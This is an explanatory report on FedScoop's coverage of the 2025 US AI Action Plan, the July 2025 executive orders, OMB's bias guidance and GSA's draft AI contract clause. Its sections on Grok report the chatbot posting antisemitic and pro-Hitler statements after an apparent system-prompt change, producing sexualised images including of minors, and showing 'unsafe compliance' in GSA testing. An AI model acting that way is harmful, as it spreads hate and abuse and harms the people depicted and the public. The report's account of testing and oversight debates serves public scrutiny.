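# FedScoop's coverage of America's AI Action Plan and the July 2025 executive orders on AI

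## The plan, the three orders and the work they gave to agencies

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a 28-page policy document on how the federal government should promote artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, days after rescinding President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. It came out on 23 July 2025, and Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day. One covers permits for data centres, another covers the export of American AI systems, and the third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers the AI models that agencies buy. Federal agencies were responsible for most of the work the plan proposed. The trade news site FedScoop reported the release and then followed what those agencies did.

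FedScoop belongs to Scoop News Group, whose other sites cover defence, cybersecurity and state government. Its readers run the government's technology or sell it, and the sellers are also its customers. Scoop News Group invites companies to promote their brands on its news sites, and FedScoop produces events with them. The software company Workday was "presenting partner" of FedScoop's *Workday Federal Forum* in November 2025. Around the next forum, in April 2026, the site ran interviews with executives from Amazon's cloud business, Deloitte and KPMG, collected in FedScoop's *Workday Federal Forum 2026* (2026), under a company byline instead of a reporter's. These ties give FedScoop a commercial interest in agencies buying more technology, including AI. The events also give its reporters access to officials. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), about a research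 hub that the Action Plan had proposed, came out of a conversation with Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, on the sidelines of the April forum. The site is strong on practical questions such as which office has which task and how far along it is. Its commercial interest gives readers more reason to consult other sources as well on whether the government should be buying AI at all.

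### What binds an agency and what does not

The Action Plan is not binding. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They called the plan's contents "policy recommendations", and the proposals under each topic are headed "Recommended Policy Actions". A week later, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, concluded that the plan alone does not require agencies or companies to do anything.

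An executive order is a written directive from the president that agencies must follow, within limits. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it. Under standard terms in the July 2025 orders, agencies must implement them "consistent with applicable law" and only as far as Congress has provided money, and outside parties cannot sue the government to enforce them.

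The next level down is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. OMB issues memoranda with detailed rules, which agencies treat as obligations. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's shared purchasing contracts, refers in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* to the "mandates" in two OMB memoranda on AI and commits to reviewing its own policy every year to keep them in force.

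The same idea can appear in the plan, an order and agency guidance. The Action Plan recommended that the government contract only with developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but didn't name an agency to carry this out. The "woke AI" order (Executive Order 14319) made the recommendation an instruction. It set two principles for the models agencies buy and a deadline for OMB to issue guidance on those principles.

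News reports can easily blur these differences. The subheadline of the April 2026 story on the Labor Department's hub calls the hub a "requirement" of the Action Plan, but the plan never required it. *Trump's Plan for AI*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in the week of the plan's release, is more careful. It describes the plan's key proposals as "just that — proposals", limited to the tools the federal government already has.

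### The plan as FedScoop reported it

FedScoop's *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate, police bias and compete* (Madison Alder, 2025) describes a plan with three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Kratsios counted over 90 federal actions in the plan, but other totals are possible because it lists them as unnumbered bullets, many of them shared between several agencies. He told reporters that the drafters had drawn on "overwhelming input from industry, academia and civil society", including more than 10,000 responses to a public request for information. CSET found many of the respondents' ideas in the plan.

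On the same call Kratsios said, in Alder's paraphrase, that agencies could accomplish all of the actions in six months to a year, which would mean by 23 July 2026 at the latest. Progress reported in later coverage can be compared with that timeline. The plan is less specific: its introduction refers to "near-term execution", and it gives no date for any of the agency tasks described below. Some of its proposals also have no natural end, such as stabilising the existing electric grid "as much as possible" and giving priority to research on new approaches to AI. Officials and critics could disagree at almost any point about whether such a task was complete. A request for information is easier to check, since OSTP either publishes one or does not.

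Several of the tasks aim to loosen regulation. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, then work with the relevant agencies to act on the answers. OMB was to work with all agencies to find, revise or repeal rules, guidance documents and agreements between agencies that unnecessarily hinder AI.

OMB's other, more contentious task was to have agencies that hand out discretionary money for AI-related programmes consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they decide on funding, and limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. Alder mentioned this alongside a vote earlier that month in which the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, 99 to 1. The comparison is fair, since funding conditions are another way to put pressure on the same laws. But her report left out the White House's qualification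 that states should stay free to pass "prudent laws", as long as these do not hold innovation back too much. The passage includes no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one, so much depends on how OMB and the funding agencies interpret it.

The White House also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934. Alder wrote in summary that the FCC would evaluate state laws "that interfere" with the Act, which assumes the interference the FCC was supposed to check for.

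The plan asked GSA to help agencies buy and share AI tools. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents, GSA should manage an "AI procurement toolbox" in coordination with OMB. Any agency could use it to choose among several models while complying with privacy, data-governance and transparency laws. Agencies could also adapt the models to their own needs and browse a catalogue of other agencies' AI uses. A second GSA programme, the "Advanced Technology Transfer and Capability Sharing Program", would quickly transfer AI tools and uses between agencies. Alder noted that GSA already had an internal platform, GSAi, with a choice of models, and was looking into connecting it with technology at other agencies. A senior administration official also told reporters that the White House expected GSA to write contract language holding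 language models to "a standard of truthfulness", which is not among GSA's tasks in the plan.

The White House proposed to formalise the existing Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council, which brings together the officials responsible for AI in each agency, as the "primary venue" for agencies to work together on adopting AI. It would work alongside the existing councils for data, information technology, personnel and privacy. Agencies would also lend each other staff with AI skills. Every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model (one of the most capable available) would get access and training, "to the maximum extent practicable".

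The White House recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, revise its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide that helps organisations identify and manage the risks of AI systems. The revision would remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. Alder reported this in the plan's own words. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so there was apparently nothing to remove. The framework does refer to DEI. One heading in NIST's online version calls for organisations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risk. NIST has since added a notice to the framework that a revised version is in progress, and it lists the Action Plan's task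 there.

FedScoop's first report covered little of the plan's technical safety research. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood" and recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpreting and controlling them. It also proposed that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It was reasonable for a trade site to pass over these proposals on the first day, since they change little for most agency technology offices, but they make the plan less purely deregulatory than its procurement and red-tape sections alone would suggest.

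### Data centres and exports

The data-centre and export orders are much more specific than the plan about who must act, but they set fewer deadlines than one might expect. The table lists each task that has a deadline, with the calendar date counted from 23 July 2025.

| Order | Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14318, data centres | Every relevant agency | Report existing exemptions from environmental review that could help data-centre projects | 10 days (2 August 2025) |
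| 14318 | Environmental Protection Agency | Write guidance to speed up reviews for the reuse of polluted sites | 180 days (19 January 2026) |
| 14318 | Army, civil works | Review nationwide water permits and determine whether data-centre work needs its own | 180 days (19 January 2026) |
| 14320, exports | Commerce Department | Establish the American AI Exports Program | 90 days (21 October 2025) |
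| 14320 | Groups of companies | Submit export proposals | 90 days after Commerce's public call |

Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. Such a project qualifies for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, though there are other ways to qualify. Factories and power equipment that data centres depend on can qualify too. The exemptions in the table's first row are "categorical exclusions" under the National Environmental Policy Act, which cover classes of action that normally have no significant environmental effect and so need no full review. Agencies had to send their existing exclusions to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which would coordinate new ones. Trump also told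 agencies to presume that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not, by itself, give the government enough control to trigger a review.

Another provision allows, but does not require, the head of the federal permitting council to put a qualifying project on a public dashboard, with a schedule for faster review, within 30 days of an agency's notice.

The provisions on funding and land, which a developer might care about most, have no deadlines. The Commerce Department must launch an initiative to provide loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. The Interior and Energy departments must offer authorisations for suitable federal sites. When the defense secretary considers it necessary or desirable, the Defense Department must identify sites on military installations and lease land competitively.

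Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), invites industry-led consortia to propose "full-stack" export packages, which include chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and finished applications. Each proposal must name target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal support sought, and comply with export controls. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and OSTP. The winners get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. A group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates this support. Consortia have 90 days to submit proposals after Commerce issues its call, for which Trump set no separate date.

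### First reactions, and what carried over from Biden

Alder found industry largely in favour and civil society groups critical, and she quoted one organisation from each side. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, called the plan "a blueprint to usher in a new era of U.S. AI dominance". He praised its support for energy and data-centre construction, exports, and the use of AI in government. Alder reported that the council's members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Oxman was therefore speaking for companies that stood to sell more in all three areas.

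Samir Jain, vice president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on civil liberties online, called the plan a "missed opportunity". He said it lacked measures to make sure that companies develop and deploy AI responsibly, and that its pressure on state laws and its provisions on bias were harmful. He also said the government should not act "as a Ministry of AI Truth". He welcomed the plan's support for openly released models and for better ways of evaluating AI. Alder gave him about as much space as Oxman, which is to FedScoop's credit given who buys its advertising.

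CSET objected instead to what the plan left out. The plan's energy section names geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion but not solar or wind. The plan also does not mention immigration, although many respondents to the public request, including Google, had stressed the need for foreign talent.

Alder also pointed out that the plan does not break completely with Biden's policies. It keeps the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a bipartisan effort at the National Science Foundation to give researchers access to computing power and data. It also recommends opening federal land to data centres and their power plants, a subject on which Biden had issued an executive order. Alder's second example needs correcting, because Trump revoked Biden's six-month-old order in section 4 of order 14318 and kept the idea of using federal land under new terms. Alder's report does not mention that the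 Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates the financing of AI exports under order 14320, goes back to Biden's presidential memorandum of June 2024.

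## The order on "woke AI", the dispute over Grok and OMB's guidance

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

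Under that broad exception, an official can ask for a speech against a carbon tax and get one. A developer can also disclose a model's slant, because Trump told OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by showing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), specifications or evaluations. An openly conservative or openly progressive model could arguably comply if its factual answers were still truthful. The order is less clear about unintended bias from training data, because it bans only the intentional encoding of judgments but still requires the model to be neutral.

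Trump presented DEI as the main danger and gave three examples, without naming the models. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, in images. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but had made them for other races. A third had asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two examples concern images, but the order binds agencies only when they buy models that answer in natural language. Trump left OMB to set out the factors for extending the principles to other kinds of AI.

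OMB's guidance was due by 20 November 2025, 120 days after the order. OMB issued it three weeks late, on 11 December, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to adopt procedures for checking the models they buy. Agencies had to put the order's terms into every language-model contract signed after the guidance came out, and to add them to existing contracts where practicable and where the contracts allowed it. From July to December, agencies had two principles to follow but no official method for applying them. GSA made its deal for the chatbot Grok during that period.

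### Objections to judging models for bias

Trump justified the order by arguing that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models*, by Miranda Nazzaro, included early responses and was published on the day Trump signed the order. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government has more leeway over services it buys for its own use, but said it may not use that power to punish a publisher whose AI services convey ideas it dislikes. Walsh also suggested that the initiative could come from "a desire to control what information is available through AI tools".

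Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics expected procurement rules to put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms that depend on government buyers. He also expected companies to be more explicit about how they check their models for neutrality.

Kratsios soon confirmed that the administration wanted to apply such pressure. *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's official record of a hearing on 10 September 2025, quotes him describing the order as a tool to "move the companies in a direction toward truth seeking and accurate models". He said the government had "a lot of leverage" because most developers were eager to sell to it, and he spoke of accurate models for the American people as well as for agencies. This weakens the customer's argument. If the purchasing rules are meant to change what everyone else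 gets, Walsh's concern applies to more than the government's own chatbots.

Ryan Hauser, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called the requirement "an impossible standard". He said Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which were already working with the Pentagon, would now have to spend more on auditing their models. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the move the "biggest error". He said objectivity is philosophically elusive and technical efforts to contain perceived bias had yet to work. He also warned that customers abroad would not want models "shaped by a foreign government's whims", which would undercut the export order Trump signed the same day. Researchers at Stanford University have also concluded that true political neutrality is impossible for a language model.

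At the September hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, said his team had just asked ChatGPT for yes-or-no answers to a series of questions. It answered "no" when asked whether God is real and whether COVID-19 was made in a lab. Schmitt offered these answers as evidence of bias. But no one-word answer about God could satisfy both believers and atheists, and the prompts left no room to acknowledge uncertainty, which the truth-seeking principle requires.

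The impossibility argument is weaker against truth-seeking, because an agency can check many factual answers against good sources. It also doesn't rule out every standard of neutrality, since a buyer could reject a model that is plainly more slanted than its competitors without finding one that is perfectly neutral. Trump allowed for some of the difficulty by telling OMB to "account for technical limitations" and to avoid over-prescription. But less prescriptive guidance would leave each agency to decide more for itself about what counts as bias.

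### Grok in government, July to October 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became the main test of whether the administration would apply its principles to a model not generally seen as woke. On 10 July 2025, two weeks before the order, FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* reported that GSA staff were discussing Grok 3 on a public page of the code-sharing site GitHub. Two people told FedScoop that Grok had recently received approval for GSAi, the agency's internal platform. A GSA spokesperson said the agency welcomed all American companies "who abide by our terms and conditions". The GitHub page was no longer public after the story ran.

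That same week Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler statements on Musk's social network X. According to FedScoop, this happened after someone apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised. Days later, on 14 July, it announced "Grok for Government", along with a Defense Department contract and a listing through GSA, as FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government* reported.

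GSA then appeared to slow down on Grok. In August it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models, but did not include Grok. Wired reported that GSA had planned a deal with xAI like those it made with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the plan fell through after the antisemitic posts. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* that the agency runs a family of models through a set of evaluations, and a safety board then considers whether the results meet its standards. Grok 3 and 4 were still going through this process.

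On 28 August more than 30 advocacy groups, led by the consumer group Public Citizen and the racial justice group Color of Change, asked OMB to bar Grok from the federal government. FedScoop covered their letter in *Advocacy groups urge OMB to bar Grok from federal government*. The groups argued that Grok's record contradicted both principles of the "woke AI" order. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Nazzaro that the government's interest in Grok "smacks of hypocrisy". Axios (2025) pointed out that most of the groups objected to many of Trump's policies and were now using one of them against Grok. The groups also wrote that agencies should not trust any language model until Congress passes robust legislation, a much wider position than their case against Grok. Neither point refutes the charge of inconsistency, because if the principles apply to every vendor, they apply to Musk's company too.

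At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Kratsios why the administration had not followed its own standards, and whether antisemitic content was acceptable because it was not woke. Kratsios replied that the order calls for "truth seeking and accurate" AI and that the administration took this seriously whatever the type of bias. When Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, pressed him about antisemitic conspiracy theories and hate speech from Grok, he agreed that her examples "obviously" failed that test, but did not say that Grok as a product was ineligible.

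Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest to getting that answer. He read out a post in which Grok had written that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", and asked whether this should disqualify xAI from federal contracts. Kratsios began with "Yes", but then said the procurement restrictions would apply to models that are not truth-seeking or accurate, as defined by guidance that OMB had yet to issue.

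On 25 September, before OMB issued its guidance, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents each until March 2027, the longest term of any OneGov AI deal to that point. The announcement cited the Action Plan but mentioned neither the "woke AI" order nor any testing. In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an agency official said GSA's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems, tested for systemic biases and looked for the root cause. The official said the chief data officer's office then determined that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines, and that monitoring would continue.

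These tests are sensible and suggest that GSA took the problem seriously. But the official's account doesn't include the results, the criteria or an explanation of what went wrong in July. If an added instruction caused the antisemitic posts, a model that passed in September could fail after another change to its system prompt, so the monitoring is important.

The groups wrote to OMB again on 29 October. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reported three requests: that OMB suspend Grok's deployment until it had completed a full compliance determination, clarify publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the order, and explain to Congress how the contract fitted the administration's standards. The letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), contains a fourth request, for the publication of any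 safety tests, red-teaming results (from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and risk assessments. Publication would have let outsiders judge GSA's testing for themselves.

The groups also overstated what Kratsios had conceded. They wrote that after Markey showed him the Grok post, he said "Yes, if the model wasn't truth seeking or accurate, it would violate" the order. In the official record, he gave that answer before the post came up, in response to a general question about a system trained to adopt "a certain political viewpoint". FedScoop's article said the question was about conservative ideology, which is closer to the letter's account than to the record. Neither GSA nor OMB responded to FedScoop's request for comment.

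### What OMB told agencies to do

OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), issued instructions to agencies on 11 December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. This "December memo" covers any language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use or modify it. Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. He also exempted AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work. Agencies should carry out their own checks on models under a free open-source licence but need not follow the full requirements for them. They should similarly document the models they build themselves and, where practicable, use the guidance when they buy image, voice and other generative tools.

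Agencies must request four things from a vendor before they buy a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

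If an agency needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, it may also ask about training that affects factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, red teaming, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. One method Vought mentioned is to give a model matching pairs of prompts on political topics and compare the answers. Agencies may ask about any development work outside the United States and any changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one, which would include American states. Resellers may have to disclose filters or instructions they added to another company's model.

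Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. This protects trade secrets, and contracting officers lose little because they could not detect political bias by inspecting the weights. Testing the model's answers is much more useful for detecting bias.

Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include contract terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies should also label the relevant disclosure requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. One biased answer would therefore not normally end a contract. The executive order also makes the vendor pay to decommission the model after such a termination, once the vendor has had a reasonable time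 to fix the problem. Vought's memo neither repeats nor cancels that provision.

Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. Their updated procurement policies must give staff a process for reporting outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

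Vought's tone is much drier than Trump's. He quoted the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the memo easier to apply evenly to bias from the left and the right, though DEI remains the only example of a dogma named in the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* noted that "woke" appears only in the title of the order, and compared the guidance to the way the government would treat high-risk contracts.

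### No pass mark for neutrality

An agency must obtain enough information to "determine whether that LLM complies" with the principles. Vought did not specify a test, a minimum score or a number of bad answers at which a model fails. Two agencies could therefore follow the memo, look at the same model card and reach opposite conclusions.

The minimum requirements look easy for xAI to meet with Grok. The company could send an agency a usage policy, a model card, some tutorials and an email address, none of which would necessarily reveal what went wrong in July 2025. GSA had already gone further in September, when it tried to reproduce the antisemitic posts. The optional questions are more useful, since an agency that asked for Grok's system prompt could look for the kind of instruction that FedScoop linked to the posts. But disclosure can also help a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle.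 The truth-seeking principle is a stronger basis for rejecting a model that repeats conspiracy theories, because its answers would still be false even if the vendor disclosed the instructions behind them.

Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, called the memo a good starting point but objected that vendors can evaluate themselves. They choose the benchmarks, run the tests and benefit from the results, and Vought set no minimum level of detail for the cards they submit. Her best example is xAI, which first released Grok 4 without a system card. A later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what xAI had done about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Hickok is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed the Grok letters, so she is a party to the dispute. Her point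 about the cards holds regardless, because any agency can check it by reading them.

She also called the wording on existing contracts "a massive loophole", since most large developers already had government deals. She is partly right, because GSA could leave its xAI agreement unchanged until March 2027 if it judged a change impracticable. But the rules for new purchases cover each "order" as well as each solicitation, so an agency that placed its first order for Grok in 2026 should have included the new terms. Hickok also complained that user feedback goes to the vendor, though agencies must have their own process for staff reports. But Vought did not require agencies to publish those reports or share them with OMB, so one agency might never learn what another had found.

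Jose Arrieta, a former GSA and health department official who now runs a technology company, was much more positive. He told Federal News Network that the memo was "guidance that enables AI" and did not ban any models. He thought it gave contracting officers the backing they need to ask vendors harder questions, and he likened it to "an early Christmas gift" for procurement and technology staff. He is probably right that a buyer with a list of required documents is better off than one without. But he also had many questions. Agencies would need new contract templates and a guide to checking vendors, and someone would have to work out how to audit a model and what kind of failure justifies termination.

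GSA tried to answer some of them with a standard contract clause, but large technology companies still had major issues with the clause's use of the principles in August 2026, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

### Grok after the memo

The dispute continued after the memo. In Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), sent to OMB on 2 February, the groups demanded an immediate suspension, a formal investigation, the disclosure of all safety testing, a public statement on whether Grok had passed an evaluation, and an explanation of the legal basis for keeping it available. The request was newly urgent because, from December 2025, Grok had produced sexualised images of women without their consent and sexualised content involving minors. The principles on truth and neutrality don't fit this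 kind of harm well. The groups' stronger argument relied on an April 2025 OMB memo that requires agencies to stop using AI systems whose risks they cannot adequately reduce.

At a House hearing in early 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Kratsios whether agencies were still paying for Grok. He said he was "not personally involved" in the procurement decision, according to Tech Policy Press.

Later in February, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team studying AI had sent top agency officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team had found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added safeguards Grok too readily did what users asked. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that GSA had kept Grok off USAi, its own testing platform,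 largely because of safety concerns. Yet GSA was offering Grok to every other agency for 42 cents. The two decisions are compatible if buyers add their own safeguards, but GSA did not publish the report, from which buyers could have learned which safeguards they needed.

The groups received no direct reply, but Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, told the newspaper that GSA evaluates leading models, including xAI's, through "a comprehensive internal review process" and had followed its established procedures. He did not say whether Grok met the two principles.

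In a freedom of information request of 14 July, Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026), Branch asked OMB for every final compliance determination and completed review of Grok. To Public Citizen's knowledge, OMB had released none. An unpublished review may exist, so the lack of published records is evidence of secrecy more than of inaction.

Meanwhile, Grok's role in government grew. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* on 1 September that the Pentagon had added Grok for Government to its AI platform, with accreditation to handle controlled unclassified information. Seven weeks later, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department had sent its acquisition leaders a memo on how to support truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in the AI they buy.

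## The GSA contract clause, from first draft to use

In July 2025, a senior administration official predicted that there would be contract language on truthfulness. GSA was a natural choice to write it because so many agencies buy through GSA. Its Multiple Award Schedule (MAS) is a standing set of pre-negotiated contracts from which any agency can order, and the discounted OneGov deals with the major AI companies also rely on it. GSA can reach most large AI vendors and their resellers by changing the Schedule's standard terms.

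GSA changes those terms in periodic "refreshes" and sends every contractor a "mass modification" to accept. Contracting officers can excuse a company from a modification but often refuse, according to the law firm Venable's client note *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), and GSA may decline to extend the contract of a company that has not acted on one. GSA once threatened to stop new orders to contractors that had not accepted a clause on vaccination. A vendor that dislikes a new clause therefore has little choice but to accept it or leave the Schedule.

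### The draft of March 2026

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It covered much more than truthfulness, and a large part of its nine pages dealt with government data. Contractors could not train models on this data and had to keep it separate from other customers' data, log any human access and delete it when the contract ended. The draft also included the Unbiased AI Principles, and a contractor that lost a contract for violating them would be liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs".

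Another provision gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor might have had to remove a content filter, for example, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* noted that the licence echoed the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" of Anthropic's models, which had led to a dispute and a governmentwide ban on the company. The article misquoted the provision as granting a "contract" rather than a licence.

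GSA also required contractors to use only American AI systems and banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. AI products often include open-source software written in several countries, so a strict reading could have excluded many American products.

The clause overrode any conflicting commercial terms, including those of a "service provider" that had not signed the contract. It made the contractor responsible for that provider's compliance, so a small reseller could have been liable for the conduct of a much larger developer.

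An agency and a contractor could agree to change some paragraphs of the clause for an individual order. The licence was in one of those paragraphs, so a vendor could have tried to negotiate away the words "any lawful Government purpose". The Unbiased AI Principles and the ban on foreign AI were not negotiable in this way.

### Two weeks to comment

GSA posted the draft on the web page for the Schedule's next refresh and gave industry until 20 March to comment. Jennifer Aubel, a consultant at the accounting firm Aprio, told FedScoop that she learned of it that evening from an automated email to subscribers. FedScoop found no sign of a public announcement beyond those emails. Aubel said contractors would have had 60 days to adopt the clause instead of the usual 90, and that she had never seen a change this large introduced this way in nearly 20 years of advising on GSA contracts.

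On 19 March, hours after FedScoop asked for comment, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and moved the clause from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32. It cited requests from industry and did not answer FedScoop's questions. The timing alone is weak evidence that the reporter's enquiry influenced the decision.

Kelsey Hayes, a government contracts lawyer, had co-written Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It called the draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define what contractors must do when they supply AI. Hayes told FedScoop that the draft's attempt to override commercial terms was "jaw-dropping". She also objected that Schedule contractors would have to police companies like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, even when those companies were not their subcontractors.

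Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, called the draft "governance by sledgehammer". She agreed with GSA that buying AI requires governance, but thought it had forced "too many competing agendas" into one document. She also expected other agencies to copy the clause once they had a template. FedScoop quoted nobody who supported the draft. Hayes and Aubel advise contractors, but Tillipman was about as critical, and the article does not present her as speaking for such clients.

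MeriTalk's *GSA’s Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector* reported similar opposition among vendors, who were concerned that the terms could conflict with federal acquisition rules and deter companies from selling to the government. One objector was the Alliance for Digital Innovation, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Palantir.

### The June revision

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, this time in the Federal Register, and took comments until 3 August. In the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it wanted feedback before taking action such as a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". This left GSA the option of using the clause before making a formal rule.

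The new draft applied only where a large language model would process government data, meaning what the government puts into the model and what comes out. It exempted models built into common products such as word processors, and contracts in which the model was incidental. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) pointed out that the government-data requirement could still cover a consultant who used a chatbot to prepare work for an agency. The draft also extended the clause beyond the Schedule to GSA's other contracts.

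GSA dropped the phrase "any lawful Government purpose" and the rule against refusals. The government could use a model only for the contract's purposes and only through the model's commercially available features. Contractors had to "maximize the use of" models under US control, rather than use American AI exclusively. They could include incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if these introduced no security or foreign-control risk.

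The revised terms also gave contractors some protection against sudden termination. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a contractor would owe decommissioning costs only if it failed to fix a violation after specific written notice. The government would have to share enough information for the contractor to understand the problem, and the contracting officer would have to cap the costs in advance as a percentage of the contract's value. Contractors could withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets.

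The rules on responsibility became more complicated. GSA divided the companies behind a model into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote a companion clause for each. The main contractor had to pass the obligations in these clauses on to those companies, which procurement lawyers call a "flowdown". Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the obligations would reach companies that might not be party to the government's contract.

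### Responsibility for open models

More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Will found that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model may never learn that a government contractor is using it, let alone see the government's data.

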